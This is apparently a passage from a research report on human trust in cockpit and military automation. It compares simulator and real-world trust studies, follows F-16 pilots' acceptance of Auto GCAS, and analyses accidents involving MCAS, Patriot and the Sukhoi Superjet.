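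But perceived safety differs from trust, because a driver could feel safe on an empty test track with a system they would not trust in traffic. Every driver also tested the real car first, so they may have recognised the system in the simulator and repeated their earlier judgements. Pilots usually use an agent in the simulator first, so they have no real flight with it to remember. With 22 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller differences.

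### Before and after real experience

The automation mostly worked in the studies above, so they cannot show whether trust became better calibrated. *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence on this, although the study did not use a simulator. In it, 106 employees of a Dutch government ministry who had never driven or ridden in a partly automated car rated how far they trusted such cars to handle 12 situations, on a scale from 1 to 5. They answered before trying two of the cars, immediately afterwards and two weeks later. Each person drove for about 20 minutes.

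Trust rose significantly in two situations and fell in five. It rose from 4.21 to 4.62 for ordinary motorway driving, where the cars stayed in their lane and kept their distance. It fell from 3.63 to 2.81 for motorway curves, where the cars sometimes strayed out of their lane and most drivers had seen this happen. It also fell from 2.69 to 2.20 for a deer crossing the road, which none of the cars could detect. These changes brought trust closer to what the cars could do, so the drivers' resolution improved as well as their general impression.

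Experience alone may not explain the improvement. Nobody encountered a deer, but an expert in the front passenger seat explained how the car worked. Trust in the car's ability to drive at night also fell, although nobody had tried it, and that fall may have been unjustified. To separate the expert's effect from the car's, a study would have to give some people the explanation without the drive.

A pilot who has only heard about an agent is in a similar position to these drivers before their first drive. The study suggests that a short period of real use can correct some expectations that are too high and some that are too low, as long as the pilot sees the agent's limits or someone explains them. It does not show whether a simulator would have corrected them equally well. Drivers might have learned the same lesson in a simulator if the simulated cars had also strayed on curves.

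### Videos of real and simulated drones

*Validating Drone Trust Testing in Navigation Deviation Cases in Simulation* (Rezaei Khavas, Meriaux and colleagues, 2023) proposes an experiment to test whether simulated drones look convincing enough to produce realistic trust ratings. Online participants would watch videos of two types of drone in a real test centre or in a detailed virtual copy of it. The 16 videos would show each drone staying on course, drifting by less than 25 centimetres, drifting further or hitting a wall. Participants would then answer questions about how much they trusted the drone as a partner for mapping a tunnel.

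The paper presents a plan and has no results. According to the paper, simulated videos produced the same trust results as real ones in the group's earlier work on collisions and lost communications. The researchers expected the same for drones that drift off course.

The plan is to treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that the real and simulated videos produced similar trust. That would not be enough, because a study with few participants will often find no significant difference even when there is one. It would be better to decide in advance how large a gap in trust would matter, such as half a point, and then check that the whole range of plausible values for the gap is smaller than that.

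These comparisons also leave out danger, since a person at home is equally safe from a real drone and a simulated one. They test whether the pictures are good enough. They are therefore a poor guide to how a pilot will feel inside an aircraft that an agent is flying. They are more useful for a pilot who directs a collaborative combat aircraft from another cockpit, because that pilot may see the drone mainly as symbols on a screen, which a simulator can copy exactly. But the pilot's own aircraft is still in danger and may depend on what the drone does.

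### What a moving simulator leaves out

A moving simulator can reproduce only part of a real ride. Papaioannou and Shyrokau (2026), in *Does the testing environment matter?*, compared carsickness on a public road, on a test track and in a moving simulator. They moved the simulator using accelerations recorded on the road drive, while 28 people inside watched sports videos. Another 47 people had already taken part on both the road and the track.

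The simulator's dose of sickening motion was about a tenth of the real car's. By the end, average sickness was 2.74 on the road, 2.34 on the track and 1.07 in the simulator, on a scale where 6 means slight nausea. The differences became significant only after about 13 minutes, so a simulator could seem like the real thing in a short session but not in a longer one.

The motion was weaker because the simulator's platform could move only 67 centimetres. Even a gentle acceleration of 1 metre per second squared would cover that distance in about 1.2 seconds. Tilting the platform can imitate a longer push, but the researchers kept the tilt too small for people to notice. Such a platform cannot reproduce the sustained g-forces of a fighter's hard turn.

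Participants also answered questions about trust and perceived safety, but the paper reports only the results on sickness. Papaioannou and Shyrokau say they are still comparing psychological factors across the three settings. Their trust results could help show whether physical discomfort lowers trust, although different people took part in the simulator group.

### What carries over to pilots

The table compares trust in the real setting with trust in simulation. It leaves out Walker and colleagues, who used no simulator, and Papaioannou and Shyrokau, who have not reported their trust results.

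| Comparison | In the real setting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation robots | People relied more on a robot that had made mistakes | Compares separate studies with different tasks |
| Morgan and colleagues | Trust was lower for left turns out of a side road, with no clear difference for right turns | The vehicle made no planned mistakes |
| Parkin and colleagues | Trust was higher in two of seven events | One difference probably came from the simulator's start |
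| Strauch and colleagues | Trust was about the same, but gaze differed | Two separate experiments with passengers |
| Wei and colleagues | Perceived safety was about the same | Everyone tried the real car first |
| Earlier drone videos | Trust was about the same | Nobody was near the drone |

These results do not support a general rule that people trust automation less in reality than in simulation. Morgan and colleagues and Parkin and colleagues both predicted this, but neither group found it consistently. If an agent flies smoothly and makes no mistakes, pilots may well give it similar average ratings in a simulator and in flight. Test pilots can probably also use a simulator to judge how the agent handles the aircraft, if it behaves there as it does in flight.

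There is much less reason to expect pilots' reliance to carry over from the simulator to the aircraft. None of these studies measured how often people took over from the same automation in both settings. The car rides were slow and had a safety driver, so participants had little reason to fear for their lives. A pilot aboard an AI-flown fighter faces faster manoeuvres and may have only a second to react. The gaze results suggest that behaviour can change even when ratings do not, so similar questionnaire scores in the simulator and the aircraft would not show that pilots check the agent equally often in both.

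The largest gap in the evidence is how pilots respond to the AI's mistakes, because the best car comparisons did not include planned failures. The evacuation experiment did, and it suggests that people under pressure may keep relying on a machine they have seen go wrong. Pilots have more expertise than those volunteers and can fly the aircraft themselves, but a flight experiment is needed to test whether this keeps them from relying on a faulty system when they are busy and short of time.

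Such an experiment is possible with existing aircraft. Before the X-62A's missile-evasion flights, test pilot students watched the agents fly the planned manoeuvres in a simulator. Researchers could add the same trust questions and planned mistakes to such simulator sessions and to the flights that follow. Safety rules would probably require every pilot to start in the simulator, so half of them could not start in the aircraft. Pilots could fly in the simulator, then in the aircraft, then in the simulator again. If trust dropped in flight and recovered afterwards, practice alone would probably not explain the change.

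The number of pilots would limit how small a change the experiment could detect. In Morgan and colleagues' study, the difference between a person's simulator and road ratings had a standard deviation of about one point. If pilots varied as much, the experiment would need about 34 of them for an 80% chance of detecting an average change of half a point. With nine pilots, as in Highland and colleagues' flights, the average change would have to be about 1.1 points to have the same chance of being detected.

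## Fighter pilots' trust in a collision-avoidance system in service

In September 2014, the US Air Force put the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which can take control of a fighter, into service on its F-16s. Researchers interviewed its test pilots, then studied squadron pilots during its early years of use. They questioned hundreds of pilots, whereas most studies of pilots and AI have small samples. They followed trust in the system from flight testing into everyday flying, but did not compare a simulator with an aircraft.

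### How Auto GCAS works

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from g-forces. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes. The company developed the collision-avoidance system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how it works:

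1. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. Software predicts the aircraft's path.
3. It works out the shape of the terrain ahead, given where the aircraft is and how it is manoeuvring.
4. It compares the path with the terrain.
5. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the recovery or switch the system off beforehand. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, move towards each other on the head-up display as the danger grows and meet when the system takes over.

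### Why it waits until the last moment

The engineers gave Auto GCAS three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a pilot comes within seconds of an accidental crash on one flight in 100,000, and the system takes control unnecessarily on one flight in 1,000. About 100 of every 101 takeovers would be unwanted, even if the system caught every real emergency.

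Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, and an unwanted automatic pull-up could ruin an attack. If this happens often, pilots may switch the system off and lose its protection. According to Niedober and colleagues, pilots had already done this with older systems that gave too many unnecessary ground warnings. In Air University's *Performance Wing Team Researches Human Machine Trust*, AFRL psychologist Joseph Lyons, who worked on the trust studies, compares bad automation to the cartoon paper clip that used to pop up on computer screens and annoyed people by getting in their way.

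In 1997, engineers ran flight tests to find out how early an automatic recovery could begin without pilots regarding it as a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The tests led to a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would clear the ground. At 600 miles per hour, an aircraft travels about 1,300 feet in that time.

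Earlier designers had judged nuisance by height above the ground. Time is a better measure because 500 feet may be plenty in level flight and far too little in a steep dive.

The limit also ruled out relying on a warning. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to consistently react and begin a proper recovery, so a warning early enough to be useful would come half a second too early and be a nuisance. The engineers therefore automated the recovery, which removed the pilot's reaction time.

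Waiting leaves less room for error. The terrain map, the aircraft's measured position and the predicted pull-up all have small errors, and the engineers had to fit the combined allowance for them into the same 1.5 seconds. They designed the system to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before.

### Trust among test pilots and engineers

Auto GCAS took 30 years to develop, and many pilots resisted the idea. In Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot*, NASA's Mark Skoog, who worked on the system, recalls early opposition from the fighter community. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (2014), Koltai, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots shortly before the system entered service. They came across the saying that flying into the ground "weeds out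 the weak", and some decision-makers still thought good pilots did not need such protection. Several of the test pilots said Auto GCAS would help their colleagues but that they did not need it themselves.

A pilot with that attitude could trust the system completely and still not bother to use it. This is the problem of misplaced self-confidence from the formal models. The programme's supporters presented Auto GCAS as an improvement in combat ability as well as safety, partly because combat systems were easier to fund. Pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology when another pilot presented it than when a manager or engineer did.

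*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that test pilots came to trust the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its high reliability in tests, the chevrons, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their training.

Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots to mark their trust on a graph of trust against capability, like Lee and See's, for when they first used the system and for the time of the study. The 11 who completed it tended to start with too little trust and finish just below the diagonal line, which represents trust that matches capability. Koltai and colleagues call the remaining gap "healthy skepticism". But the pilots judged both their trust and the system's capability, so the graph shows only that their trust roughly matched their own opinion of what the system could do. A pilot who greatly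 overestimated Auto GCAS might still have put a mark on the line. The pilots also had to remember how much they had trusted the system at the start, which for half of them was at least two and a half years earlier.

Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers, who described similar scepticism and drew similar graphs. One engineer marked separate points for pilots' trust that the system would save the aircraft and their trust that it would not interfere, which a single rating would have combined.

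Both groups also rated on a ten-level scale how much automation they would accept. Most chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Niedober and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the engineers understood the pilots. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 46% of the engineers predicted that pilots would choose level 7, and they may have assumed that pilots thought as they did. Still, the two groups rated each other as competent, and pilots said their good opinion of the developers had raised their trust before they flew with the system.

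The study's participants had helped to develop or test Auto GCAS, so they were likely to view it favourably, as Koltai and colleagues acknowledge.

### Three years with squadron pilots

AFRL then began a field study of pilots who had not helped develop the system. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) lists planned visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises the results from about 500 F-16 pilots.

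| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | Moderate to high | Very high in all groups |
| Had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Knowledge of the system | Little, with much confusion | Growing | Good, and part of pilot training |

In the first-year survey, three factors were independently linked to trust: how well pilots thought the system performed, how much benefit they saw in it, and their score on the Perfect Automation Schema, which measures whether people expect automation to be flawless. The survey can't show which came first. For example, seeing the benefits may make pilots trust the system, or pilots who already trust it may be more likely to see them.

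*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) also analysed survey answers from 142 F-16 pilots. Pilots who found the system useful were much more likely to use it. Ease of use was only moderately related to how useful they found it, which is unsurprising for a system that works without any action from the pilot.

In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report the first year's interviews and conclude that pilots generally welcomed the system and trusted it appropriately. This is compatible with Lyons's description of trust as "moderate at best", because moderate trust can be appropriate. The system was new, it had made many early errors, and few pilots had seen it act.

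Pilots' trust depended partly on how they explained those errors. Ho and colleagues found that pilots tended to blame hardware, which let them keep trusting the system's design. Keeping that trust is reasonable if a technician finds and replaces a broken sensor, but it would be a mistake if the cause were in the software, which other F-16s share. Lyons likewise reports that technical information about what had gone wrong was important to trust after an error.

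Early rescues raised trust considerably. In one, an Arizona student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up as he regained consciousness. A video from his head-up display spread through the squadrons, and Lyons calls it the tipping point in the second year.

That year, pilots also became more worried about a new kind of unwanted activation, but their trust kept rising. By the third year, pilots could understand the problem, predict it and do something about it, and a fix was on the way. Engineers had tried to eliminate nuisance activations before the system entered service, so the new problem shows that flight tests had not covered everything squadrons would do. But an occasional fault that pilots could anticipate seems to have damaged trust less than the unexplained errors of the first year.

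It's hard to say how much each influence contributed. Pilots also practised with a related function that lets them start a similar recovery themselves, so many had felt the manoeuvre without being in danger. Fewer pilots answered each year, and if those who disliked the system were more likely to stop, average trust would have risen even without anyone changing their mind.

### Leaving the system switched on

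Pilots rely on Auto GCAS by leaving it on. In the first year, some units flew with it off, and some turned it off for formation flights. They may have done so even if they trusted the system. If there are 100 unwanted pull-ups for each real rescue, as in the earlier example, leaving the system on is worthwhile as long as a crash is more than 100 times as bad as an unwanted pull-up. That is easily true for a pilot flying alone, but it may not be true a few feet from another aircraft, where an unexpected pull-up could cause a collision.

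Unit policy also directly affects reliance, so the hours a pilot flew with the system on would be weak evidence of that pilot's trust unless the pilot could choose whether to use it.

Overtrust would more likely show up as riskier flying. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he had already felt more comfortable flying lower because of it. Some test pilots liked that the chevrons let them see a recovery coming and pull up first, while others feared that pilots would use the chevrons to see how close to the ground they could get. Ho and colleagues found that the chevrons could change how squadron pilots flew. By the third year, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing, or diving to fire at targets on the ground.

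Using the Auto GCAS chevrons as a cue could be sensible or dangerous. Pilots gain some protection if they normally pull up well before the chevrons meet and treat them as a last reminder, but if they plan each dive around the chevrons, they make a backup system part of the normal procedure. If Auto GCAS stops 98% of crashes, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many near-crashes to cancel out its benefit. But the 98% comes from past crashes, in which pilots weren't deliberately flying close to the system's limits. If the system stopped only 80% of the crashes that this new behaviour led to, five times as many near-crashes would cancel out the benefit.

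### Counting the saves

In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said that Auto GCAS, which Israel is about to install on its F-16s, had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Twelve aircraft in about twelve years is one a year across a fleet of hundreds, so most pilots will learn about saves only from other people.

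Experts don't always agree on what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with F-22s, which use a simpler version of the system with a minimum altitude set by the pilot. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counted only one. That was in June 2020, when a disoriented pilot rolled almost upside down and dived at about 600 miles per hour before the software pulled the aircraft up. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot heard an alert and recovered by hand. The Safety Center reasoned that without the alert the pilot would probably have gone below the minimum altitude or hit the water.

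Even an undisputed count of saves does not give a success rate, because it leaves out failures. Twelve saves and no failures would support a true rate of at least 78%, by the clean-record bound. If three aircraft had also crashed despite a working system, the observed rate would be 80% (12 of 15), and the lower bound would be well below that. Pilots who hear mainly about saves will tend to overestimate the success rate.

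Most activations also weren't saves. If 34% of the 77 pilots surveyed in the third year had experienced an activation, that is about 26 pilots, more than twice the number of F-16 saves credited in twelve years. Some of the rest may have come just before the pilot would have pulled up anyway, and some may have been false. Lyons notes that little was known about activations outside testing, so researchers could not check whether pilots' trust matched the system's record in service.

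### From test pilots to squadron pilots

Test pilots trusted Auto GCAS highly, but squadron pilots trusted it less at first. The test pilots had all flown with it, typically over several years, and had seen it work repeatedly. In the first year, squadron pilots had mostly never seen it act and were often confused about what it did. Their trust rose to a similar level only after two more years of saves, training and direct experience.

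Squadron pilots' respect for the test community helped them trust Auto GCAS early on. But Koltai and colleagues also heard false gossip that the system had failed in a crash, when the aircraft did not have it installed. Some pilots thought they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had used a different system with a similar name.

The test pilots correctly foresaw that nuisance activations and the chevrons would matter, but they were less accurate in predicting how much squadron pilots would trust the system. Test pilots might likewise find many of a new AI agent's weaknesses, while squadron pilots would still need their own experience to decide how far to trust it. This comparison between test and squadron pilots is rough because the two groups answered different questions and nobody followed the same people from testing into a squadron.

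### How a dogfighting agent differs

Auto GCAS is easier to trust than an AI that dogfights. It follows fixed rules to do one job, and engineers can explain exactly when it should act. It also takes over for only a few seconds, when a pilot who hasn't started to react has almost no chance of recovering. In the formal models, P_man is then close to zero, so even an imperfect automatic recovery is better than none. In a dogfight, the pilot may fly nearly as well as the AI, so a small error in trust can lead to the wrong choice between them.

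The pilot's job also differs, because with Auto GCAS the pilot flies and the automation steps in, whereas a dogfighting agent flies and the pilot steps in. High trust in Auto GCAS is therefore weak evidence of whether pilots would monitor an agent well. It is more relevant to pilots' trust in run-time assurance.

It is also easier to tell when a collision-avoidance system has succeeded than when an air-combat agent has. Anyone watching the video can see that the system worked when an F-16 with an unconscious pilot rolls upright and climbs away from the ground. But if an agent breaks off an attack, the pilot may not know, even after the fight, whether that was a mistake.

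## Accidents that involved misplaced trust or distrust

Squadron pilots had years to learn how far to trust Auto GCAS, but the people in the accidents below had minutes or seconds to work out what an automated system was doing. Their chances depended heavily on assumptions designers and trainers had made long before.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. They tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. Boeing countered this with MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that lowers the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing on the tail. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the original version worked:

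1. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. A bad reading from one sensor was enough.
2. It moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel.
4. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Two cutout switches elsewhere in the cockpit stopped all electric commands to the stabiliser.

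Boeing had to judge how dangerous it would be if MCAS lowered the nose by mistake. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it assumed that pilots would easily recognise the fault, counter it immediately and follow a procedure they knew by heart. Pilots then tried the failure in an engineering simulator, where Boeing made the stabiliser move as it would under MCAS. They saw the nose drop and the trim wheel turn, and felt the control column grow heavier. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

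Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the sensor fault that caused it or the fault's other effects. In both crashes, the left sensor gave far too high a reading. This also set off the stick shaker (which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall) and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's.

Three crews met the real fault:

| | Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
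|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| What the crew did | Countered several nose-down movements, then used the cutout switches | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | Countered two movements, the first only partly, then used the cutout switches |
| Outcome | Landed safely | All 189 aboard died | All 157 aboard died |

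The Ethiopian crew turned off the right switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold it level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric commands to raise the nose about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that someone had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing had left MCAS out of pilots' training because it expected them to recognise a malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar problem, according to Flying magazine. The Lion Air crews did not know the system existed. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual include a description of the effects of a bad sensor and an instruction to use the cutout switches and leave them off, so the Ethiopian crew had more guidance than the Lion Air crews.

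The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS, so it makes little sense to say they trusted it too much or too little. Boeing, however, had too much confidence in the pilots. In the terms of the formal models, it overestimated P_man, the chance that a person succeeds after taking over, because it measured pilots' responses in easier conditions than the real failure would create. Suppose 99 in 100 pilots respond correctly when only the stabiliser moves, but 60 in 100 do when the column is also shaking and the instruments disagree. Someone relying on the easier test would estimate a 1% chance of a wrong response, when the chance in the real failure is 40%.

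The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect of many alerts at once. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely countered several movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself, then set the cutout switches back to normal to see whether the problem would return. The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in a statement that its recommendations were not an analysis of the pilots' actions. The NTSB's findings are strong evidence that Boeing tested the wrong situation, but they don't establish how much better another crew could have done.

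A similar untested assumption preceded the crash of a Canadian military Cyclone helicopter. Canadian Aviator reports that the helicopter's designers never intended pilots to override the autopilot for long periods, so nobody tested what would happen if they did. The pilot made a sharp manoeuvre without knowing that the software would try to regain control.

In an AI-flown fighter, a failing sensor that gives the agent false data may also corrupt the pilot's display and set off warnings. If engineers test takeovers in a simulator session where the agent starts to fly badly but everything else works, they would overestimate how well the pilot can take over in flight.

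### Patriot and the symbol on the screen

Patriot is a US Army system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where objects are much easier to misidentify.

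The Army initially told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came away confident in it. Hawley describes anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but says the apparent success led to complacency. By 2003, crews had learned to trust the system in general because of its record against one kind of target.

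On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British board of inquiry's findings. The Tornado's flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. Before firing, they sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that its own crew did not know about.

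According to MIT Technology Review, operators see the computer's conclusions as icons. A missile icon looks the same whether the match was close or barely good enough, so it does little to help the crew decide how much to trust it in a given case.

The British board listed several contributory factors, and most of them arose before the crew sat down at the screen:

- The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the board thought they should have covered the ones Iraq was known to have.
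- Crews had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal.

The board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. It estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an earlier review for the Army Research Laboratory, gives less than 10 seconds. The difference matters because the crew could have questioned the symbol in a minute but hardly in 10 seconds. The board's figure is probably better, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements,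 while Hawley mentions his figure in passing.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British findings are consistent with this, because the board criticised the rules themselves.

The second shootdown came after commanders had tried to make the system safer. They kept it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before any missile left. Hawley describes what followed:

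1. Radar interference produced a false track, which the computer classified as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare for a shot.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The missile's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, and found a US Navy F/A-18.

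The pilot died. The director may not have known, or may have forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode. He misjudged what the automation would do next, and he could have done so even if he completely distrusted Patriot's decisions. Commanders had added the standby step because they no longer trusted the system to fire on its own.

### How often Patriot was right

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the 2003 war a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable. But the board also found the system poorly suited to that war. Its operation was "largely automatic", and operators had trained to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but the war involved only nine missile engagements and some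 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

Patriot's error rate can be calculated per flight or per engagement. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. But Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, so two in 11, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The rate per flight describes the risk to a Tornado pilot flying home, but an operator deciding whether to fire needs something closer to the rate per engagement.

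The second figure depends on how many real missiles there are. If the enemy had launched 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, only about 0.2% of its engagements would have been wrong. Crews who trained for a heavy attack could therefore have learned a level of trust that was well calibrated for such an attack but too high for the war they fought, even though the software was the same. The same could happen to a pilot who learns to trust an agent's target identification in a simulator where almost every contact is hostile.

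Crews also needed to trust Patriot's classifications to different degrees for different kinds of target. By Hawley's count, nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were against real ones. The only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile was against the Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it shows how little crews could infer about anti-radiation missile symbols from the record against ballistic missiles. These figures also cover only the occasions when Patriot fired, so they leave out any false symbols that crews rightly ignored.

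Operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Hawley reports that developers assumed operators would make up for this but never tested whether they could. Boeing did test its assumption about pilots, but in conditions that were too easy.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but the immediate response in 2003 was more drastic. The Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask permission. The restriction did no harm because no more missiles came, but under heavy attack this remedy for overreliance could have led to harmful disuse.

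### Distrust in two crashes

Crashes caused by distrust are harder to identify, because people may have many reasons for not using automation. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, a 2017 presentation by military researchers Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, gives the example of a UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter crash. Four Louisiana National Guardsmen and seven Marines died when the helicopter hit the water off Florida at night in fog. The researchers state that the crew set up the automatic hover but did not engage it until far too late, and ask, "Why the reluctance to use automation?"

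The investigation gives little support for that reading. Marine Corps Times' *Black Hawk tragedy orders were ignored and 11 men died* (2015), based on the investigators' report, describes a crew who took off on 10 March 2015 in worse weather than their orders allowed and soon became disoriented. The pilot handed control to the co-pilot, who was also disoriented and suggested engaging the autopilot. It did not work because the helicopter was already "outside the required flight parameters".

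They might have engaged it in time if they had thought of it sooner, and distrust could have contributed to the delay. But disorientation explains the delay at least as well, since people who do not realise they have lost track of which way they are moving have no reason to ask for help. Unfamiliarity is another possible explanation, as the co-pilot had only 13 hours in this model with night-vision goggles. The slides contain no evidence of what the crew thought of the automation. The investigators did identify misplaced trust in a person, writing that the crews probably did not challenge the decision to fly because of their "high respect and over-confidence" in the pilot.

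One example is the Sukhoi Superjet that crashed on 9 May 2012 while demonstrating the new airliner to potential buyers in Indonesia. The National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) is the official account. The crew had permission to descend to 6,000 feet and fly a circle to the right. FlightGlobal reports that the captain, distracted by a long conversation unrelated to the flight, stopped turning, and the crew unintentionally left the circle.

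Thirty-eight seconds before a Sukhoi Superjet hit Mount Salak, its terrain-warning system alerted the crew to ground ahead and told them to pull up. It then sounded "avoid terrain" six times. The captain switched the warning off because he assumed the system's database had a fault. All 45 people aboard were killed. Investigators ruled out technical failure, according to the South China Morning Post's *Human error caused fatal Sukhoi Superjet crash report says*.

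This fits the definition of disuse, since the system was working and the captain rejected its warning. It also shows how a reasonable-sounding belief can lead to a terrible decision. Suppose the captain, who thought he was still circling over safe ground, would have put the chance of a mountain ahead at 1 in 1,000, and that the system gives a false warning in 1 of every 100 such situations. After a warning, the chance of a mountain ahead would still be only about 9%. A pilot could respect the system and still conclude that this warning was probably false.

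But as with Auto GCAS and its unwanted pull-ups, a warning that is probably false can still be worth obeying, because a crash is so much worse than an unnecessary climb. The captain could have climbed first and investigated the database afterwards. So his error may have been less in how much he trusted the system than in making his response depend on whether he believed the warning.

Distrust was only one cause of the accident. According to *Circle of Confusion* (Lacagnina, 2013), the factors investigators cited included the crew's unfamiliarity with the mountains, the distracting conversation, and the lack of a minimum-altitude warning for air traffic controllers. A captain who knew the terrain might have obeyed the cockpit warning even with no more trust in the system.

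### Hindsight and missing successes

The Superjet investigators ran a simulation and found that the crew could have avoided the mountain by responding within 24 seconds of the first warning (Claims Journal, 2012). This establishes that the aircraft could have avoided the mountain, but it is weaker evidence of how a surprised crew would respond, especially if the pilots in the simulation knew that the mountain was there. Boeing's tests had a related problem, since pilots in an assessment of a stabiliser fault have good reason to expect one.

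After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile in flight, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. A fair judgement would depend on what the crew's screens showed at each moment and how often the same information had accompanied a real missile.

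Accident reports also contain little information about the occasions when reliance worked, so accident counts alone can't show whether pilots should rely on automation less. Suppose investigators blame excessive reliance for 30 crashes and too little reliance for 10. If pilots relied on automation on three million flights and rejected it on 100,000, the crash rates would be 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Relying on automation would be ten times safer, even though excessive reliance would appear in three times as many accident reports. The Patriot record is unusual because it includes both the nine missiles and the 41,000 flights, which are needed to put the two shootdowns in proportion.

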